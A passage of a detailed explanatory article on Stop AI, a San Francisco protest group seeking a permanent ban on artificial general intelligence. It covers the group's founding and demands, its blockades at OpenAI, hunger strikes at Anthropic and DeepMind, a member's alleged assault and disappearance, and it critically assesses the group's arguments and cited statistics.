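# Stop AI: the civil disobedience campaign for a permanent ban on artificial general intelligence

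## The founding of Stop AI in 2024 and its demand for a permanent ban

Stop AI is a small protest group in the San Francisco Bay Area that wants governments to permanently ban the development of artificial general intelligence. Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter founded it in 2024, though neither was still a member by the end of 2025. It has little money and relies on volunteers. In Techdirt's *Radicalized Anti-AI Activist Should Be A Wake Up Call For Doomer Rhetoric* (2025), Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communication researcher and persistent critic of the group, repeats a count of four full-time members and about 15 part-time helpers. In the group's best-known actions, members blocked the doors of the San Francisco offices of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and waited for the police.

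Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work. Stop AI's written proposal to governments defines it more strictly, as an AI more intelligent and more economically productive than any one human in every domain. Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is AI far more capable than people at nearly everything. Stop AI expects AGI to become ASI quickly, because an AGI that was better than people at AI research could redesign itself, and the redesigned system could do the same again.

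Civil disobedience means openly and nonviolently breaking a law for a public cause and accepting the legal consequences. Kirchner and Reichstadter expected to be arrested and wanted to explain their reasons in court.

### Out of PauseAI

Both founders came from PauseAI, a movement that the Dutch entrepreneur Joep Meindertsma started in 2023 to campaign lawfully for a halt to the most advanced AI development. PauseAI US, led by Holly Elmore, is a separate organization. Kirchner was a former electrical technician and neuroscience student who moved to the Bay Area from Seattle, according to the public broadcaster KQED. Reichstadter had worked as a jeweler for 20 years and had a degree in physics and mathematics.

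Reichstadter was also an experienced protester. In April 2022, he spent two weeks on hunger strike outside the offices of the mayor of Miami-Dade County to draw attention to climate change (Morgan, 2026). That June, he stayed on top of a bridge in Washington, D.C., for 28 hours to protest the Supreme Court's decision to overturn Roe v. Wade, and said in a video from the bridge that civil resistance works. In 2025, he went on hunger strike again, outside the AI company Anthropic.

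Transformer's *A brief guide to the groups protesting over AI* describes "No AGI" as an informal hashtag, but by February 2024 Kirchner was already presenting it as a group that he led. On 12 February, No AGI and PauseAI brought dozens of people to OpenAI's headquarters to protest the company's decision to delete a ban on military uses from its usage policy, shortly before news that it was taking the Pentagon as a client. PauseAI (2024) listed Kirchner as co-organizer.

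The two organizers already wanted different things. In VentureBeat's *Protesters gather outside OpenAI office opposing military AI and AGI*, Elmore asked for a global pause on frontier development "until it's safe". Kirchner said that "we really shouldn't be building AGI in the first place" and suggested whole brain emulation, which means copying a human brain in software, as a better research goal. He told the reporter that AGI posed a "psychological threat" because people would lose the meaning they draw from work if it did everything for them. This objection applies even to a perfectly safe AGI, so Kirchner had grounds for a permanent ban before the group wrote down its argument about extinction.

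By 29 August 2024, the date on the proposal, No AGI had become Stop AI. Most accounts give it two founders. Stop AI listed the same two in an April 2025 press release (Stop AI, 2025), but in July it added a third co-founder, Derek Allen, who had taken part in a blockade that February (Stop AI, 2025). Neither list includes Remmelt Ellen, an early organizer and later an adviser, or Wynd Kaufmyn, a computer science teacher who began attending meetings after she met the founders at a demonstration.

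"I kicked them out," Elmore told Goldman (2026) in *Pause AI and Stop AI*, because the two men were pushing for civil disobedience that would break the law. According to an earlier PauseAI US statement in *OpenAI locks down San Francisco offices*, the men started Stop AI because PauseAI US leaders would not let them chain themselves to OpenAI's doors or obstruct people leaving. PauseAI US volunteers sign an agreement to stay nonviolent and obey the law.

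The founders' side describes the split as a choice. In Morgan's version, Reichstadter and Kirchner met through PauseAI, bonded over the direct action it forbade, and formed a group that would allow it. In their proposal, they argued that if AGI might arrive within a year or two, everything "short of violence" is justified, and a criminal record won't matter to people who are dead. PauseAI US gave its account while it was distancing itself from alleged threats and violence by others, so it had a motive to emphasize its distance from Stop AI. But neither side disputes that the quarrel was about breaking the law.

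### The demand

The disagreement over aims is separate from the one over tactics, since a group could break the law to win a pause or lobby lawfully for a permanent ban. PauseAI (2024) asked for a halt to training systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, until developers know how to build them safely and keep them under democratic control. Its proposed treaty would set up an international agency, modeled on the one for atomic energy, to approve large training runs. By February 2025 PauseAI (2025) was calling this a "temporary pause". The pause could still last forever, because PauseAI accepts that making such systems safe may be impossible and says that in that case nobody should ever train them.

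Stop AI's proposal leaves no such condition open. Governments should shut down all work on general-purpose models, destroy the existing ones and never permit them again. "General-purpose" covers any model as capable as GPT-4 or more so. The proposal also calls for:

- the break-up of companies devoted solely to general-purpose AI, and of the relevant divisions elsewhere
- tracking of computer hardware in the way states track supplies for nuclear weapons
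- a federal agency whose expert staff have no stake in AI and believe that controlling an AGI is impossible
- bans on AI in mass surveillance and censorship, on open release of large models, and on AI in fields where biased training data does more harm than good
- protection of voting, assembly and free speech from AI
- attention to polls, including one in which 63% of Americans wanted regulators to prevent superintelligence

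Stop AI differs from PauseAI most clearly in its rule about the agency's staff. PauseAI would allow the pause to end if AI were proven safe, whereas Stop AI would hire only regulators who already believed such a proof was impossible.

The proposal would not necessarily ban all AI, "just whatever is necessary to keep humanity alive." Tools for a single domain could stay in principle, but the proposal would restrict them heavily. It would ban all AI-generated images, video, audio and text, and let any profession vote to ban a tool to protect its jobs. It would also cap the computation used to train a model, measured in FLOPs (individual arithmetic operations). Models above 10^25 FLOPs, roughly GPT-4's total, would be removed immediately. Neural networks above 10^12 FLOPs would be phased out more slowly to avoid a collapse of infrastructure, although the group would accept such a collapse over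 extinction.

The lower cap appears to mistake computing speed for total computation. The proposal likens 10^12 FLOPs to the power of IBM's Watson, which won the quiz show Jeopardy in 2011 and which it rates at 80 teraFLOPs. That rating measures operations per second, while the cap limits the total operations used in training, so a machine of Watson's speed would reach the cap in about an eightieth of a second. Read literally, the cap would rule out almost any useful neural network, including the specialized tools the group says it wants to spare.

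Earlier versions of the demand were harsher. Techdirt reports that the group's first website set the danger threshold at 10^23 FLOPs, and that a since-deleted proposal made life in prison the penalty for exceeding 10^25. The demand has also become more explicitly international, and in 2026 Morgan described the goal as a permanent and binding international ban on both AGI and ASI.

### Why permanent

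Kirchner summarized the argument to KQED outside OpenAI in February 2025, saying that nobody can prove something smarter than people will stay safe forever and never want something that leads to human extinction.

The proposal starts by arguing that a system smarter than humans could drive them to extinction, as humans have done to many less intelligent species, often without meaning to. This analogy doesn't establish how likely extinction is, but the argument only requires that it be possible. The proposal adds that the mistake would be final, because "there is no turning off a superintelligence".

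Stop AI wants to know that a system will behave well indefinitely, but an experiment can only show that it has behaved well so far. In *Why Stop AI is barricading OpenAI* (2024), Ellen argues on the group's behalf that nobody can test an AGI in advance, because none exists. Ellen also argues that mathematics can't settle the matter, because no sound model could track how a machine that modifies itself will affect the world around it over time.

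The last step in Stop AI's argument is that without that proof, no benefit justifies building AGI, not even a cure for cancer. The ban it demands is permanent because no technique could provide experimental proof about all future time. Other campaigners argue from the present state of knowledge, so better techniques could in principle answer their objections. For example, the organizers of a Washington march for a treaty against superintelligence, in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies' *March to Stop Superintelligence*, predict that everyone will die if anyone builds one with "anything remotely like current techniques".

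Ellen goes further and puts the long-run risk above 99%. He argues that complex machinery fails now and then, so an AGI that persists long enough will eventually have a lethal failure. The arithmetic is right if the yearly risk stays constant, but at one chance in a thousand each year, the total takes about 4,600 years to pass 99%. If the yearly risk falls fast enough, the total never reaches that level. Ellen answers that control has fundamental limits. The machine's parts need conditions that would kill people, such as extreme temperatures, and the parts that best secure those conditions will multiply, whatever the system was designed to do. This theory of how AGI would evolve needs much more support than the point that proof is lacking. Ellen concedes that the group's press release made "a reasoning leap" from the missing proof to the 99%.

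An obvious objection is that no technology meets this standard. Nobody has experimental proof that a vaccine or a power station will stay safe forever, yet societies use both. Whole brain emulation, which Kirchner proposed as an alternative in 2024, would fail too if an emulated mind surpassed ordinary human minds. A defender of the ban could reply that when a vaccine or power station fails, there are survivors who can learn from the failure. This is a good reason to require more evidence of safety for AGI than for a vaccine, but it does not show that certainty is required. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) instead examines how high a probability of catastrophe a benevolent planner would accept in return for faster growth. Ellen also offers a softer standard, a guarantee that long-term risk stays below some "reasonably tiny" threshold. Developers could conceivably meet that standard, and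 a ban based on it would be conditional, much like PauseAI's.

A ban is also hard to enforce, because a ban in one country moves the work to another. PauseAI expects no country to stop alone for long, so it puts a treaty first. Its *Theory of Change* cites the treaties that banned blinding laser weapons and CFCs. Stop AI proposes to start with the United States, because the leading companies are there, and to win the ban through mass protest. Its members would then help people in China and Russia resist their governments peacefully if those governments refused to listen. The group admits that this may fail and says that people should be prepared to die in the attempt.

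A treaty is the more plausible route, though not an easy one. Scher (2025), in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, draws on arms control to propose one and acknowledges how hard it would be to tell dangerous AI work from benign. PauseAI expects that training a potentially superintelligent model will one day cost a few thousand dollars or less, perhaps on consumer hardware. A permanent ban would therefore be harder to enforce than a pause that lasts only until someone solves the safety problem, because it would have to hold even after training no longer requires large, visible data centers. Stop AI anticipates cheaper training in its proposal and addresses it with the 10^12 cap.

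### The figures on the flyers

None of this reasoning depends on a numerical estimate of the risk, and Ellen calls asking people for their probability of doom "a lousy epistemic process". The group's publicity still leads with such estimates. According to *Next Protest at OpenAI*, Stop AI's notice for one demonstration, 2,700 AI researchers said in a poll that AGI has a 19% chance of causing human extinction.

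The poll, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), surveyed 2,778 researchers in late 2023 for the research group AI Impacts. It put three versions of the extinction question to different people. Each version asked for the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species" from a slightly different cause.

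| Cause in the question | Answers | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 1,321 | 16.2% | 5% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI systems | 661 | 19.4% | 10% |
| Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | 655 | 14.4% | 5% |

The 19% is therefore a mean, the highest of three, and comes from 661 people's answers. The median answer was 10%, so at least half of them said 10% or less, and a minority with very high estimates pulled the mean up. The question also covered permanent disempowerment, which people could survive, and it did not mention AGI.

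The figure is also odd because researchers gave higher estimates for extinction through losing control of AI than for extinction from AI advances in general, even though the first is one case of the second and so cannot be more likely. Grace and colleagues treat such effects of wording as evidence against the accuracy of the forecasts. Only 15% of the researchers they contacted took part. A fair version of the flyer would say that the median researcher in the survey gave 5% or 10%, depending on the question, which is still a startling estimate for a profession to give about its own work.

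In October 2024 the group's press release put the experts' range at 14–30%. Ellen publicly corrected it, explaining that a colleague had combined figures from two different surveys and that the higher figure came from a small sample with a self-selection problem. Survey results can depend more on who answers than on how the question is worded. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a mean estimate of 50.5% among the audience at a Harvard event on AI risk before the event began.

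The notice also cites individuals' estimates, all of them high. It lists Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate and AI pioneer, at 50%. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) gives the same figure, but KQED reports that members often cite Hinton for 20%. The notice lists the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy at 99.99%, while *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) puts him at 99%. That paper contrasts him with Yann LeCun, another prominent AI researcher, who thinks the probability is effectively zero and does not appear in the notice.

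Stop AI's claim that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said AGI would arrive in 2025 is even weaker. The group's proposal cites an interview in which Altman was asked what he was excited about for 2025 and answered "AGI". Ellen thought the idea of AGI within a year made no sense.

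## Blockades at OpenAI and the hunger strike outside Anthropic, 2024 to 2025

Stop AI's proposal to governments gives two explanations of how blockades could lead to a worldwide ban on AGI. In the first, arrests attract attention, which brings in more participants until there are enough to force governments to act. Stop AI plans to bring 3.5% of the population into active protest. In the second, a small group stops the companies' work by repeatedly barricading AI offices and data centers, which Stop AI writes could "very easily" stop AGI.

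### How disruption is supposed to lead to a ban

The 3.5% figure comes from Erica Chenoweth, a political scientist who studies how protest movements bring down governments. As Stop AI reads the research, a movement that gets 3.5% of a country's people into active peaceful protest will very probably succeed, and peaceful movements succeed about twice as often as armed ones. In the United States, 3.5% is about 12 million people. The group thought it could reach that number because polls already showed majorities in favor of slowing AI down.

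Stop AI's main example is Just Stop Oil, a British climate group that blocked roads and company entrances to demand an end to new oil and gas licenses. Stop AI wrote in 2024 that Just Stop Oil had just won this demand with far less than 1% of the British population. Just Stop Oil may have helped, but it is hard to know how much, because the Labour Party put the policy in its manifesto before winning the July 2024 election, and much larger environmental organizations had also asked for it.

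*Inside the AI resistance* (Morgan, 2026) names Extinction Rebellion, another British climate group, as a second model. The organizers also consulted Gene Sharp's *The Methods of Nonviolent Action* (1973), a catalog of tactics that includes sit-ins, "nonviolent obstruction" and "seeking imprisonment".

In *Why Stop AI is barricading OpenAI*, Ellen was more modest about what a blockade could do. He thought a small group could be a persistent nuisance to OpenAI and show worried members of the public that they could act too. Many communities would then have to work together to restrict the data, labor and hardware that AI companies need. He didn't put much weight on the polls, because clicking on an answer commits a person to very little.

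Ellen also hoped that the founders could win in court by pleading necessity, a defense that excuses a crime if it prevents a greater and imminent harm and no lawful alternative exists. If they won, he wrote, the group might be able to block AI offices "to our heart's content". He admitted that climate activists had used the defense with mixed results. Even an acquittal would not have guaranteed the same outcome in later trials, because one jury's verdict does not bind the next.

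Some readers of Ellen's post doubted that the attention would help. One predicted that the 99% figure for extinction in the group's press release would make the group look like "an easily dismissible crank". Another replied that the public's view of activists seems to have little to do with what experts think. A third pointed out that Ellen had argued at length that AGI was dangerous but had not explained why disruptive protest would help. Ellen agreed and said he had no time to write a fuller case.

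### The blockades

The blockades began in September 2024, although Reichstadter later described them as running from October to February. Stop AI listed three in a notice for the founders' first trial date. On September 12, protesters blocked the road in front of OpenAI's office in the Mission Bay district. On September 24 and October 21, they blocked the entrance to another OpenAI office, on Florida Street. The notice names only Kirchner and Reichstadter as defendants.

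Ellen announced the plan for the October 21 blockade in advance. The protesters would sit down at the gate at noon and wait for the police to arrest them. After each release they would block the gate again, until a judge kept them in custody to await trial.

They did block the entrance that day, but they did not keep returning to block it. The next known blockade came four months later. In between, on January 10, 2025, Stop AI held a protest at OpenAI and promised not to block a road or an entrance. "We just plan to hold signs," it told the 18 people who registered. The idea that a few people can physically stop AI development depends on repeated blockades, and four known blockades in less than six months could not have taken up much of OpenAI's working time.

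The best-documented blockade took place on February 22, 2025. Stop AI advertised it as a "legal protest" outside OpenAI's Mission Bay headquarters, and 75 people registered. Besides the usual demand for a ban, the organizers wanted a federal investigation into the death of Suchir Balaji, a former OpenAI researcher who had publicly accused the company of violating copyright law. The medical examiner ruled the death a suicide, which Balaji's parents dispute. Stop AI's notice stated as fact that someone had killed him, but Kirchner told a reporter at the protest only that this was possible.

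The notice did not mention civil disobedience, but the group said beforehand that at least six people would risk arrest by sitting down in front of the doors, according to Fox LA's *'Stop AI' organization protest outside OpenAI headquarters*. Golden Gate Xpress' *Protesters gather against OpenAI, show support for Suchir Balaji* reported that about 35 people came.

Kirchner told the crowd through a bullhorn that they were going to lock the doors and put their bodies on the line to try to prevent OpenAI from building AGI. Reichstadter claimed a "right of necessity" to stop an imminent threat. He then locked a steel chain through the front door handles and sat down in front with others. OpenAI's offices were closed that day, according to KQED, whose reporter was there.

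The San Francisco District Attorney's press release *Jury Convicts Woman of Trespassing and Interfering with Business After Chaining Doors* gives the fullest account of the police response, based on testimony from a later trial. OpenAI called 911 and asked the police to remove the protesters. Officers told the protesters that they were on private property but could continue if they moved a few feet to the public sidewalk, and they refused. This is the prosecution's version, but the defendants openly admit that they blocked the doors.

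The police warned the protesters that they faced misdemeanor trespassing charges, punishable by up to six months in jail or a $1,000 fine. They then arrested three of the five people at the entrance, one by one, and cut the chain with bolt cutters. Allen kept speaking as officers walked him to the police van, telling the crowd they could do exactly what he was doing. Officers also detained Reichstadter and Kaufmyn. Kaufmyn later stood trial on charges that included interfering with a business, trespassing with intent to interfere, unlawful assembly and refusing to disperse.

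If the protesters had stayed on the sidewalk, they would have been in almost the same place with the same audience. The only difference was the locked door, which on a Saturday kept few people, if any, from their work. So the blockade can't have slowed OpenAI down directly, and any value it had must have come from the publicity.

Reichstadter told KQED that the blockades had "gotten attention around the world" and credited them with the subpoena that Altman received on stage in November 2025. OpenAI did not respond publicly to the February protest or its demands at the time.

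There is much less evidence that attention brought in participants. Levy (2025), reporting for the Bay Area radio station KALW, lists a monthly protest among the group's activities by November 2025. These protests were lawful and small. Stop AI's page for one undated protest at OpenAI shows 40 registrations, and its page for another shows 13. Registrations also seem to overstate turnout, since 75 people registered for the February 22 protest and about 35 came, some of them for Balaji. Gazetteer SF's *A Stop AI activist is standing trial after blockading OpenAI HQ* reports that about 20 members attended an event in 2026.

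Most of the recruits whom reporters have described came to Stop AI through other causes. Kaufmyn met the founders at a demonstration about Palestine, and Phoebe Thomas Sorgen, a 71-year-old longtime activist, met Reichstadter at a protest against the Trump administration's immigration policies. Neither joined because she had seen someone arrested on the news. Two cases are weak evidence, but they matter more in a group this small.

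### The hunger strikes

Reichstadter's next protest, the hunger strike outside Anthropic, blocked nobody and was probably not a Stop AI action. Morgan reports that he left the group in August 2025 amid internal disputes, while Goldman reports that Stop AI says it removed him that year. Levy and Transformer still count the hunger strike among the group's activities.

On September 1, 2025, Reichstadter set up a folding chair and a chalkboard outside Anthropic's headquarters in San Francisco. He took only water, vitamins and electrolytes. In his opening statement, he called on the company's managers, directors and employees to stop what they were doing, repair the harm already done and do everything in their power to end the race to AGI. A user of the forum LessWrong reposted the statement in *Hunger strike in front of Anthropic by one guy*.

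Reichstadter made a narrower request in a letter to Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. He asked Amodei to stop developing advanced AI and to do all he could to stop the global race. If Amodei was unwilling, Reichstadter wanted him to explain face to face why he had the right to put society in danger. Zhou (2025), in *Man Goes on Hunger Strike in San Francisco*, dates the letter to September 2. The San Francisco Standard's *Hunger strikers in SF and London* reports that Reichstadter handed it to a security guard in the lobby on the first day of the strike.

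On the ninth day, Reichstadter told Wilkins that his goal was "to either stop work, or receive an explanation" (*Anti-AGI Protester Now on Day Nine of Hunger Strike*). He told The San Francisco Standard that he would continue until Amodei agreed to a meeting, so Amodei could have met the fallback demand with a single conversation.

Former OpenAI executives founded Anthropic, which emphasizes safety research. A commenter on LessWrong argued that this emphasis was the reason to hold the hunger strike there, because many employees cared about safety and a hungry man at the entrance would cause more argument among them than at a company that cared less. Amodei also spoke publicly about the risks of AI and would look inconsistent if he ignored the protest. The commenter thought Reichstadter had a much better chance of getting a meeting at Anthropic than at OpenAI.

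Reichstadter also seems to have had the employees in mind. In a video call with another hunger striker, he retold the biblical story in which Abraham bargains with God to spare Sodom if ten righteous people live there. "Let's see if there are 10 people of integrity at Anthropic," he said.

The other striker was Denys Sheremet, outside the London offices of Google DeepMind, Google's main AI laboratory. Michaël Trazzi, a filmmaker and former AI researcher, had begun a hunger strike there a few days after Reichstadter began his. Wilkins reports that the London protesters did not coordinate with Reichstadter beforehand, but Trazzi wrote in *Hunger strike 2, this time in front of DeepMind* that he was there to support Reichstadter.

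The London strikers made a more specific demand. They wanted Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, to say publicly that the company would stop developing its most advanced models if all the other major AI companies agreed to do the same. This is much closer to PauseAI's position than to Stop AI's. DeepMind could have agreed without stopping anything, because the promise would take effect only if its competitors made it too.

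Trazzi stopped after about a week. He had fainted, and two doctors advised him to end the fast. Sheremet continued. He had said at the start that he would stay for one to three weeks unless Google acted sooner.

Reichstadter ended his hunger strike after 30 days. In a final statement, he accused the companies of a "malignant conspiracy against the safety and security of the human race" and governments of protecting it. Morgan wrote in February 2026 that neither Anthropic nor DeepMind had responded.

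Trazzi thinks the London strike was worthwhile. In *The hunger strike to stop the AI race*, he introduces his 22-minute documentary about it and says that DeepMind employees supported the protest internally. Their support would matter because a company can ignore a stranger outside more easily than its own researchers. But Trazzi took part in the strike, and private sympathy may not change company policy. Skeptics within the AI safety community had objected that a hunger strike casts its target as a villain, which may push away the people it needs to persuade.

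The hunger strikes were at least as effective as the blockades at attracting publicity. Business Insider, The Verge and Sky News all covered them, and nobody had to go to court. Reichstadter's example also brought in a new participant, Trazzi, within days, as Stop AI's theory predicts. Trazzi said he probably would not have been outside DeepMind without it. This suggests that personal sacrifice can attract attention and imitators without an arrest, though there were very few imitators.

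### What research on protest suggests

Stop AI reports Chenoweth's findings more or less correctly but applies them to a different kind of campaign. In a talk on the subtitling site Amara, Chenoweth describes collecting data on all major campaigns since 1900 to overthrow a government or liberate a territory. In *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011), Chenoweth and Maria Stephan counted 323 campaigns up to 2006 and found that 53% of the nonviolent ones succeeded, compared with 26% of the violent ones.

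None of these campaigns sought to ban a technology. Stop AI tries to justify the comparison by calling the US government "tyrannical" because it won't protect people from AI. It then says that the 3.5% figure is "only meant to show the power of peaceful protest", but makes 3.5% its target in the next paragraph. Calling a government tyrannical does not make the comparison valid. Mass protest can bring down a ruler when soldiers and officials stop obeying orders. The nearest equivalent in AI would be engineers refusing to build the systems, which 12 million people in the streets would not necessarily cause.

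In *Questions, Answers, and Some Cautionary Updates Regarding the 3.5% Rule* (2020), Chenoweth also warns that the 3.5% figure is a rule of thumb about past campaigns, not a guarantee, and identifies two campaigns, in Brunei and Bahrain, that passed the threshold and failed. Large movements may succeed partly because their cause was already popular, which would also help explain their size.

A small group might still help its cause without reaching any threshold, through the radical flank effect. This is the effect, good or bad, that a movement's more extreme groups have on support for its moderate ones. *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) reports two online experiments on it, with 2,772 participants in total. Participants read about a moderate group in the animal rights or climate movement, and the researchers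 varied the tactics and agenda of a more radical group in the same movement. When the radical group used radical tactics, participants supported the moderate group more, because it seemed less extreme by comparison. A radical agenda alone did not have this effect.

Ostarek, Simpson and colleagues (2024) looked for the same effect outside the laboratory in *Radical climate protests linked to increases in public support for moderate organizations*. They surveyed 1,415 people in Britain before and after Just Stop Oil spent a week in November 2022 disrupting the M25, the motorway around London. Support for Friends of the Earth, a moderate environmental organization, rose modestly, from about 50% to about 53%, and people who had become more aware of Just Stop Oil tended to support Friends of the Earth more. The study had no comparison group that missed the protests, and a United Nations climate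 summit was in the news at the same time.

Radical tactics seem to reduce support for the groups that use them. In *The activist's dilemma* (2020), Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff ran six experiments in which people read about protests of varying severity. The more harmful or disruptive the protest, the less people supported the movement behind it, partly because they identified less with the protesters. This is a problem for Stop AI's theory, which depends on people joining. The research gives more reason to expect its blockades to help PauseAI, which does not want to be associated with Stop AI, than to help Stop AI itself.

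Even that benefit probably requires much more public attention than Stop AI gets, because people can compare a radical group with a moderate one only if they have heard of both. Just Stop Oil held up traffic on one of Britain's busiest roads, and about half the public already supported Friends of the Earth. Stop AI draws about 20 people to an event, and PauseAI is not widely known, so I would not expect a national poll to detect any effect from Stop AI chaining a door. Surveys of attitudes also don't show whether a government passed a law or a company changed its plans.

 

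The protests could more plausibly have affected the few thousand people who work at the leading AI companies or on AI safety, among whom 20 protesters can become well known. Stop AI became known to them partly by confronting possible allies. According to Transformer, a Stop AI protester climbed on stage at an effective altruism conference in February 2025 and insulted both the audience and the speaker, who chairs a trust that helps to oversee Anthropic. In April, a protester shouted at an event with Yoshua Bengio, an AI pioneer who has also warned of extinction. Nobody has measured whether these disruptions made PauseAI look reasonable by comparison or made all protest against AI look worse.

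## Sam Kirchner's break with the group and the dispute over violence, November 2025 to April 2026

On October 28, 2025, Stop AI's members elected Matthew Hall, who goes by Yakko, as their new leader. Hall had joined that year and wanted a less frightening message. Morgan quotes him telling The Daily Californian that people who get too scared "just kind of shut down". Kirchner preferred the older style of message, such as a banner that read "AI Will Kill Us All". Less than four weeks after the election, Kirchner was out of the group, the police were looking for him and OpenAI had locked down its San Francisco offices.

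### The week of the lockdown

On Sunday, November 16, members met to plan a demonstration. Hall and Kaufmyn say Kirchner objected to the wording of the message and walked out. According to Hall, Kirchner came back later and asked for access to the group's money, then hit him several times in the head when Hall refused. Kaufmyn did not see the alleged assault.

Stop AI says it met Kirchner later that day, and that he accepted responsibility and agreed to publicly acknowledge what he had done. Hall says Kirchner apologized on Monday morning but also told him that "the non-violence ship has sailed for me". Members called the San Francisco police that day to say they were worried about what Kirchner might do, but nothing came of the call. The group then handled the matter privately and was still in touch with him on Thursday evening.

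On Friday, November 21, Kirchner was due in court with his co-defendants over the blockades. Stop AI had invited reporters to hear the defendants speak on the courthouse steps at 8 a.m., and its press release, which Weiss-Blatt found for Techdirt, listed Kirchner as a speaker. Shortly before 4 a.m., he posted that he was no longer part of Stop AI. Members went to his home that morning and found it unlocked, with no sign of him. He did not appear in court, and Judge Maria E. Evangelista issued a bench warrant for his arrest, KQED reports.

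Just before 11 a.m., the police received a 911 call about a man allegedly making threats near OpenAI's Mission Bay offices. According to WIRED, OpenAI told employees to stay inside, remove their badges when leaving and avoid clothing with the company's logo. A member of its communications team wrote on the company's Slack that a man from Stop AI had "expressed interest in causing physical harm to OpenAI employees". A senior member of the security team later wrote that there was no sign of an active threat.

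Accounts differ on how serious the threat was. The San Francisco Standard reported in early December that callers had told the police Kirchner had threatened to go to several OpenAI offices and "murder people". On an archived police radio recording, an unidentified speaker said that the suspect might have bought weapons, and the police later warned that he could be armed and dangerous. Stop AI said that Hall feared Kirchner might get a weapon, but that as of Thursday the group had not believed he had one or could get one, and that it knew of no specific threat. Kirchner's only known public statement that day was that he had left the group. He did not immediately reply to WIRED and has not publicly given his side of the alleged assault.

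Morgan traces the lockdown to a call from a Stop AI member. If that is right, the first callers may have known of no specific threat, and their warning may have become more definite as it passed from them to police to OpenAI. But another caller may have heard something the group had not. Both explanations remain possible because no reporter has identified the callers.

Kirchner was still missing when Goldman wrote about the group in April 2026. According to Gazetteer SF, nobody in Stop AI had seen him by mid-2026, when the group held a press conference before Kaufmyn's trial. Kaufmyn used the event's livestream to ask Kirchner to get in touch. Nobody has reported that Kirchner attacked anyone at an AI company.

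### The response from Stop AI and its allies

Stop AI called the police again on November 21 and warned security staff at the major American AI companies. The next day it published a statement that named Kirchner, described the alleged assault and said it had expelled him.

City Journal, though hostile to the group, gave it some credit for this. It argued that Kirchner and Stop AI together supplied nearly all the conditions for "a righteous assassin", lacking only a circle of friends willing to look the other way. His colleagues, who were best placed to hear him renounce nonviolence, called the police within about a day. But they waited until Friday to warn the companies, which is harder to defend if they took Hall's fears seriously on Monday.

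The statement ended with a message to Kirchner that he had not "yet crossed a line you can't come back from", followed by "We will NEVER pause. We WILL win." On the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site used by many people in AI safety, one reader called the last line inappropriate on a day when hundreds of people feared for their safety, and wanted Kirchner out of AI work for good. Another thought the remark about not crossing a line meant only that he had not actually harmed anyone. Telling a missing man that he can still come back makes sense if he might read it, but the slogan had no such purpose and turned a safety warning into campaign material.

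PauseAI US said it had not worked with Stop AI since Stop AI's founding and that it "categorically" condemned violence and threats. It added that organizers at its own protests turn away signs with words or images that might suggest violence, such as blood. John Sherman, a podcast host who had interviewed Kirchner in 2024, publicly begged him not to do anything violent, saying it "would fail miserably, with terrible consequences for the movement". Sherman also took down the interview and a documentary he had made with Stop AI.

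Ellen criticized fellow campaigners, asking them to act with care and to stop saying that "AGI may kill us all by 2027".

Hall spent two and a half weeks looking for Kirchner, according to SFGATE's *Bay Area tech activist's dramatic disappearance leads to grueling search*. Members told SFGATE that they had also lost their subpoena to Altman, because Kirchner's disappearance made him miss the hearing where the court was to discuss it.

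*Trial for Stop-AI activists begins* (Levy, 2025) called Hall Stop AI's interim leader. By February 2026 the group had a leadership council that included Kaufmyn, and by April it had five coleaders, one of them Valerie Sizemore. Members of Extinction Rebellion were mentoring the group in "regenerative culture", their term for building healthy relationships among activists through mutual care. Kaufmyn told Morgan that Stop AI now talked more about surveillance, autonomous weapons and job losses, and did not want its message "to be all doom".

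Stop AI's last public event of 2025 was a vigil at San Francisco City Hall, where members prayed for the protection of every human life, including the lives of people who work at AI companies. The belief that the other side's lives are sacred is a reason to reject violence however the campaign is going. Sherman instead argued that violence would fail, which persuades only someone who still thinks nonviolence might work. Kirchner no longer thought so, if Hall quotes him correctly.

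Hall's election came before the break with Kirchner, so the softer message was partly a cause of the dispute as well as a response to it. The shift to a softer message was incomplete. On the morning of the lockdown, Kaufmyn told reporters that there was a credible risk of human extinction within one to three years. At the press conference in mid-2026, David Krueger, an AI researcher whose nonprofit is loosely affiliated with Stop AI, said that AI companies had "put a gun to all of our heads".

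### Whether Reichstadter is still a member

On April 14, 2026, Stop AI posted that it had removed both Kirchner and Reichstadter in 2025. Morgan's account that Reichstadter left could be a kinder description of the same event. But Reichstadter kept appearing with the group. He spoke outside the courthouse on November 21, 2025, and KQED still called him a member in December. He spoke again at the mid-2026 press conference, and Gazetteer SF described him as "arguably the most radical and well-known activist currently affiliated with Stop AI".

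The shared court case explains some of this, since co-defendants have reason to appear together whether or not they belong to the same group, and a reporter could easily mistake a co-defendant for a member. It does not fully explain why Reichstadter spoke at the mid-2026 press conference, which Stop AI organized for Kaufmyn's trial after publicly saying that he was out of the group. He may have rejoined, or the group may have removed him from its decisions but not from its events. Stop AI has not publicly clarified his status.

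Reichstadter wrote one of the most violent sentences that critics quote against Stop AI. In September 2024, he posted that if people took precautions against AGI developers proportional to the danger, many of the developers "would have a bullet put through their head". His own protests have been nonviolent, and he said outside the courthouse in November that he would do whatever it "nonviolently takes". Stop AI disowned him four days after an attack on Altman's home, when it had an obvious reason to distance itself from its founders.

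### The attack on Sam Altman's home

At about 4 a.m. on April 10, 2026, someone threw a firebomb at Altman's house in San Francisco and set an exterior gate on fire. Authorities allege that the attacker was Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas who had written about AI's risk to humanity, and that he had traveled to the city to kill Altman, according to Rodriguez, Lozano and Oyekanmi (2026). He then allegedly went to OpenAI's headquarters, tried to break the glass doors with a chair and threatened to burn the building.

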